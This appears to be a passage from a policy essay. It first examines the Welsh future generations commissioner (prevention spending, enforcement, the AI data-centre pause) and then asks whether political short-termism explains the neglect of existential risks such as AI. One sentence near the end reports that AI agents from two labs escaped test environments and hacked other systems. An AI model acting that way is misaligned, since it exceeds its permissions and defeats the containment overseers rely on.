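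| Publish a timetable for evaluating the Act | Auditor General | Accepted in principle, with no decision before the May 2026 election |

### The dispute over money for prevention

The Act comes closest to calling for policy investment in its emphasis on prevention. A health board that helps people stay active now should have fewer patients later. But its budget is short this year, and the Welsh Sports Association told the committee that public bodies tend to meet such shortages by cutting services that bring long-term benefits. A government could commit itself in advance by ring-fencing some money for prevention, so that nobody could spend it on the current emergency.

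The government objected that public bodies need to control their own budgets, and councils had repeatedly asked for fewer restrictions on their money. It also argued that prevention should influence every decision, so singling out some spending as preventive would undermine the broader approach.

The first objection is reasonable, because a fixed sum for prevention could leave a hospital short of money in a bad winter. The second is weaker, and the committee rejected it. The government had already agreed a definition of prevention with the commissioner's office, and without a way to identify preventive spending, nobody can tell whether it is rising. Ring-fencing would still give public bodies a reason to relabel existing work as prevention, so someone would have to check how they apply the definition.

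The government's reply to Crompton is harder to defend. He had asked it to measure preventive spending better, build prevention into the budget process, protect it locally and learn from other countries. Much of this would not need ring-fencing, and the committee noted that some of it could mean giving public bodies more freedom over their money. The government rejected his proposals with largely the same arguments it used against Walker. The committee has asked the next government to reconsider.

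### Persuasion or enforcement

Nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, a food policy campaign group, cited failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thinks courts could enforce some of the Act's duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties concern procedure, so a body that lost in court might only have to reconsider its decision, and could then reach the same one.

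Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the committee that not giving people enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice", meant to promote better decisions. She saw no need for stronger enforcement, though an official confirmed that the government had not considered the specific proposals put to the inquiry.

Many witnesses agreed with Hutt. The Welsh NHS Confederation, Natural Resources Wales and others feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with concern about legal compliance. A health board that expected a lawsuit might do only what its lawyers said the Act required. Two academics also noted that Israel had abolished its more powerful commissioner.

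Several of these witnesses work for bodies that enforcement would target, so their preference for persuasion is unsurprising. But Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed the Act, also favour it. Critics already see the box-ticking that enforcement is supposed to cause, despite ten years of encouragement. Wales Environment Link argues that advice suited the early years, when public bodies were still learning their duties.

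Section 20 reviews are stronger than persuasion but weaker than enforcement. By March 2026 there had been only two, both under Howe, who said that merely threatening a review had sometimes prompted a body to act. The committee considers the reviews effective, but the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that nobody could say whether they had led to any change.

Reviews are also expensive. The commissioner's office used to build up reserves to pay for later reviews, but a change in accounting rules stopped this. A commissioner who wants to investigate ministers may therefore have to ask them for the money. The committee called this "unacceptable" and wanted a solution before the May election.

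The rule has not stopped reviews altogether. In July 2026 Walker began a third review, Project Ynni, into how Welsh ministers and public bodies plan energy policy and infrastructure, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

The committee took a middle position, recommending that the next government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, and consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the office by early 2029. Howe wants a narrower power to go to court when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. That would be less likely to damage the commissioner's relations with other bodies, but it would achieve little unless the Act also required bodies to do more than reply to a review.

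### The call to pause AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards in place, and to bring its decisions into line with the Act (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, 21 November 2026).

The concerns behind the wider campaign are mostly about resources. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists electricity, water, land and wildlife among the issues. A planned AI growth zone in south Wales, an area set aside for data centres, could draw more than 1 gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to about 13% of the country's generating capacity in 2024. Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), a petition already running in October, adds extreme heat and air pollution. It also says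 some councils have approved applications without fully considering the effects.

Ministers had intervened in one case before Walker's call, so that intervention was not a response to it. On 12 November, Shipton (2026) reported in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* that they had taken over the decision on a very large data centre less than a day before Cardiff councillors were due to consider it. Ministers had evidently not agreed to a general pause by 4 December, when the countryside charity CPRW joined the call. CPRW wants approvals to stop until someone has assessed the combined environmental impact (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

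The previous government was less concerned. In January 2026 a member of the Senedd asked how it was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. The government replied, in the Senedd's *WQ98006* (2026), that a new advisory group would help it understand the environmental effects and that officials were discussing cooling technology with operators.

The dispute is therefore about the local effects of data centres, not the dangers of AI itself. A pause would protect Welsh rivers and power supplies, but companies could train the same models elsewhere. Local effects are a reasonable priority for an office whose remit is Wales, where ministers control planning decisions but not AI companies. The dispute also shows that a body set up to protect future generations may first deal with AI through data centres' demand for water and electricity.

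### What the office's survival shows

The Welsh office has survived for a decade and become well known abroad. Howe has advised more than 30 governments on copying the model since leaving the post in January 2023, according to Nation.Cymru. This record partly supports John and MacAskill's advice to begin with modest bodies. But a government has little reason to abolish an office it can safely ignore, so survival alone doesn't show that the office has much effect.

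The office has also been tested less than its age suggests, because Labour led the Welsh Government from the passage of the Act until 2026. Until then, it had never faced a change of governing party, which is when John and MacAskill expect stronger bodies to be most at risk. Nation.Cymru describes Walker as "another Labour insider". Since Labour lost power, Walker has begun a review of energy policy, warned ministers about the M4 and asked them to stop approving data centres. How ministers treat the office after this will be better evidence of its durability than the previous ten years.

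In Future Generations Wales' *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, Walker welcomed the new government's plans for a national food strategy, more Welsh ownership of renewable energy and ambitious targets for nature, which reflect the office's recommendations. This overlap doesn't show that the office influenced the plans, because a party may adopt such policies because its members want them, and a commissioner may recommend them because they are already popular.

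Researchers could separate these explanations only by making comparisons. They could compare how much Welsh and English health services spent on prevention before and after 2015, though they would need to allow for differences in funding and in how the two countries handled the pandemic. They could also check whether the eight public bodies that came under the Act in 2024, years after most of the others, made different decisions once the duty took effect. This group is small, and ministers chose which bodies to add, but the bodies' earlier decisions would give some idea of how they behaved without the Act.

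The previous government had a research fellow design a possible evaluation but left its successor to decide whether to carry it out. The committee wants a quicker review, with draft findings by June 2027. If that review covers only bodies already subject to the Act, it may show whether they comply, but it can't show what they would have done without the Act.

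## Does political short-termism explain the neglect of AI risk and other existential risks?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed billions would not qualify if humanity ever recovered, even after thousands of years. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century is about 5%, but the chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe is only 0.1%. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% and from AI at 10%. By Shulman and Thornley's count, the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

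People who worry about these risks often blame short-termism for their neglect. Prevention costs money now, and when it works nothing happens, so voters see no result to reward. Many of the people it protects have not been born. Ord, who has discussed existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, adds in *The Precipice* (2020) that "the sheer gravity of the issue" is itself a political obstacle. But he also describes carelessness that had little to do with elections. For example, before the first nuclear test, scientists did not check carefully enough whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

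### Do voters reward prevention?

Researchers can't test this argument on existential catastrophes, but they can use floods and hurricanes as a substitute. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending in American counties to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then measured how the vote for the president's party changed within each county, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and the previous result.

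Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage in a single election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and additional projects might save less.

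Despite the paper's title, its evidence does not point clearly to impatient voters. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, though both follow soon after a disaster. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so a later president getting the credit was not the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra doubt that short-sightedness explains the result, because spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. That test is weaker because it varies when the government spent the money, not when voters would benefit.

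### Voters may want prevention but not notice it

Later surveys suggest that people value preparedness more than the election results imply. Bechtel and Mannino (*Ready When the Big One Comes?*, 2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, compared with roughly 3% in the federal government's actual spending, which was about 30 times as high on relief as on preparedness. The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about $2 million more than the least patient. Respondents who read that preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more than those who did not.

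Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged governors described as having raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

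Respondents may have been trying to sound responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters usually agreed to pay for prevention, approving 82% of these measures, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them over a similar period. With 11 cases, that gap could easily be chance, and politicians may hold these votes just after a disaster, when they expect to win.

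The two sets of findings can both be true. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had done, whereas in real life people notice a relief cheque more readily than a stronger levee. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on state legislators, politicians typically assume that voters care more about relief than preparedness.

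A government that neglects prevention because nobody notices prevention is still short-termist, but better publicity might solve the problem, whereas more patient voters would not. Preventing existential catastrophes is harder to publicise than preventing floods, because residents can see a flood wall hold, but no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Voters also could not punish a government for failing to prevent human extinction, because none of them would survive.

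### Other reasons to neglect a risk

Even a perfectly patient government might spend too little on preventing global catastrophes. The United States would pay the full cost of its own prevention programmes, but most of the people they protected would live elsewhere, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, it would not be worth the cost to the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill, though each would still prefer the others to pay.

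Separately, rivalry may lead a government to race to build advanced AI even though it accepts that the technology is dangerous, because it fears a rival's AI more than its own. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are also the most likely to go ahead. One careless competitor can therefore cause a disaster that several others were careful to avoid.

Industry influence may also matter. Strict rules would impose large costs on a few AI companies, which follow policy closely, while the benefits would be spread over everyone. In Jacobs's pension cases, such organised groups often decided the outcome. But companies do not always oppose restrictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI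 can get*. A company may want rules that also bind its competitors, or that it has helped to write.

Finally, officials may consider the risk negligible. Estimates of it rest heavily on judgement, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. Neglecting the risk for this reason isn't short-termism, even if the officials are wrong about it.

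Flood protection helps to separate these explanations. The benefits of an American levee stay mostly in America, no foreign rival gains an advantage while the United States builds it, and nobody doubts that rivers flood. The government underspent anyway, so something like short-termism probably affects existential risks too. But the 2022 federal budget included $754 billion for defence (Schmidt and Barrett 2023, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*), even though deterrence, like flood protection, succeeds when nothing happens. Governments evidently can pay for this kind of prevention when people believe in the threat and powerful groups want the money spent.

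### What would ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, even though extinction would rule out so many future lives. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's figures to get a 17% risk of one over the next century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If the risk is the same every decade, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

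They then estimate that a package of measures, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans already alive.

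The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is their own judgement and does not come from any trial. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. On the same cautious assumptions, the package would stop paying for itself if the reduction were less than about 0.06 points. Their case for pandemic prevention is firmer because it does not depend on an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year.

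Shulman and Thornley also warn longtermists against asking for much more than this. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify very high taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade citizens to pay voluntarily for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

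The economist Charles Jones reaches even larger numbers for AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he starts from the value of about $10 million per life usually used in the United States. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% extinction risk after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations.

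Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, and it was at least 1%, or about $280 billion a year in the United States, in 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them, the optimal amount was zero. It would also be zero in the main case if the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Disbelief in the risk is therefore a more serious explanation for its neglect than it first appears. Jones also had to assume how effective the money would be, and nobody has shown how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year usefully on AI safety.

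### Why present bias alone is too weak

To see how much present bias could matter, suppose a country of 330 million people values each life at $10 million. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk that everyone dies is then worth 330 million × $10 million × 0.001, or $3.3 trillion. If present bias halves the value of everything later than now, the benefit is still worth $1.65 trillion, about four times the cost of a $400 billion programme. Present bias would have to remove about 88% of the benefit to make the programme seem not worth its cost.

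The two-party model from earlier does not produce a bias that strong. It assumes that parties care less about public benefits while they are in opposition, but politicians presumably want to stay alive whether or not they hold office. They might still try to leave paying for prevention to their opponents.

Spending the money might still not help a governing party win votes, because the $3.3 trillion is a gain to society as a whole. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief brought in votes at a rate of about 37,000 per $1 billion, while preparedness brought in none that they could measure. A minister who cared only about re-election would choose relief even if preparedness saved the country 15 times what it cost. Electoral incentives could therefore still explain the neglect, although the calculation rules out mild present bias as a full explanation.

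### What if the danger is only one or two elections away?

Much of the argument about short-termism assumes that the danger is distant. In 2022, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months before the next US presidential election. Meeting that target would bring the decisive period within the careers of politicians now in office, though the target is not a forecast of catastrophe.

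Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, personally estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade comes to about 4% per presidential term, which would give even a president who never thought beyond the next election reason to care.

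A nearer danger does not weaken every cause of neglect, however.

| Cause of neglect | Likely effect of a nearer danger |
|---|---|
| Short political horizons | Weaker, because the benefit arrives while today's politicians are in office |
| Present bias | Little change, because it shrinks a benefit two years away as much as one 50 years away |
| Benefits to other countries | No change |
| Rivalry between states | Probably stronger, because the advantage from winning is closer too |
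| Industry influence | Probably stronger, if AI companies grow richer |
| Disbelief | Weaker, if people see convincing warning signs |

American voters, at least, are no longer indifferent to AI risk. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Public disbelief is therefore a poor explanation for inaction in the United States. But people can worry about a risk without changing how they vote, as the disaster studies show.

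Congress has not yet passed a ban in response to this concern. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and AI with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Major laws often take years to pass, so three months without a vote is little evidence of why Congress has not acted.

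The European Union has gone further with ordinary regulation. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Even so, governments that face regular elections passed it without a futures assembly or an upper house for future generations.

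### Which reforms could arrive in time?

Of John and MacAskill's four reforms, research institutes could probably help soonest. A government could hire specialists within months to test AI models and brief legislators, especially if it expanded an existing office. This would address disbelief and ignorance about the risks, but a well-informed government might still race its rivals to develop AI.

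A permanent futures assembly would take longer, but a temporary one could finish within a year, as the French climate convention did. An assembly on AI could tell politicians what ordinary people would accept after hearing the evidence, which polls cannot do. It would need a promise of a prompt vote in the legislature to avoid the French convention's disappointments.

Posterity impact statements are poorly suited to AI risk because they apply to proposed laws, and a company does not need a new law to train a more powerful model. They might even delay an AI safety bill while officials assessed its effects over centuries. An upper house for future generations would almost certainly come too late, since it would need constitutional change. A commissioner like the Welsh one can speak up quickly, as the call to pause data centres showed, but has no authority over AI companies.

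If the danger is only a few years away, laws on testing, security and model release deserve priority, and so do agreements between the leading AI countries. Agreements would also address rivalry and the problem of shared benefits, which none of the four reforms addresses directly.

Schmidt and Barrett distinguish this "urgent" approach from a "patient" one, which aims for better institutions even if they take a long time to build. Good institutions help with many problems, including ones nobody has foreseen, and tend to last. A competent public health agency, for example, will be useful whichever pathogen comes next. Schmidt and Barrett suggest making institutions better at experimenting and learning from mistakes, rather than designing an ideal government for the distant future.

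The patient approach also needs fewer controversial assumptions. Preventing extinction this decade has enormous long-run value only if humanity then has a good chance of surviving for a very long time and it is better for more happy people to exist. Better institutions can improve life over the next few centuries even if both assumptions are false. They would also remain useful if AI progress slowed, or if the worst danger turned out to be a pandemic.

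If powerful AI is coming soon, institutional reform is more urgent but has less time to work. Schmidt and Barrett note that powerful AI could lock in a government or a set of values for a very long time, which makes it more important to have good institutions beforehand. But an institution that takes 30 years to mature will not help if the lock-in happens in ten. Slow reform is still a sensible hedge against being wrong about AI, and it need not take much money from urgent work, since an office like the Welsh commissioner's is cheap. Legislators' time is scarcer, and a parliament that spends a session designing an upper house for future generations has less time to regulate AI.
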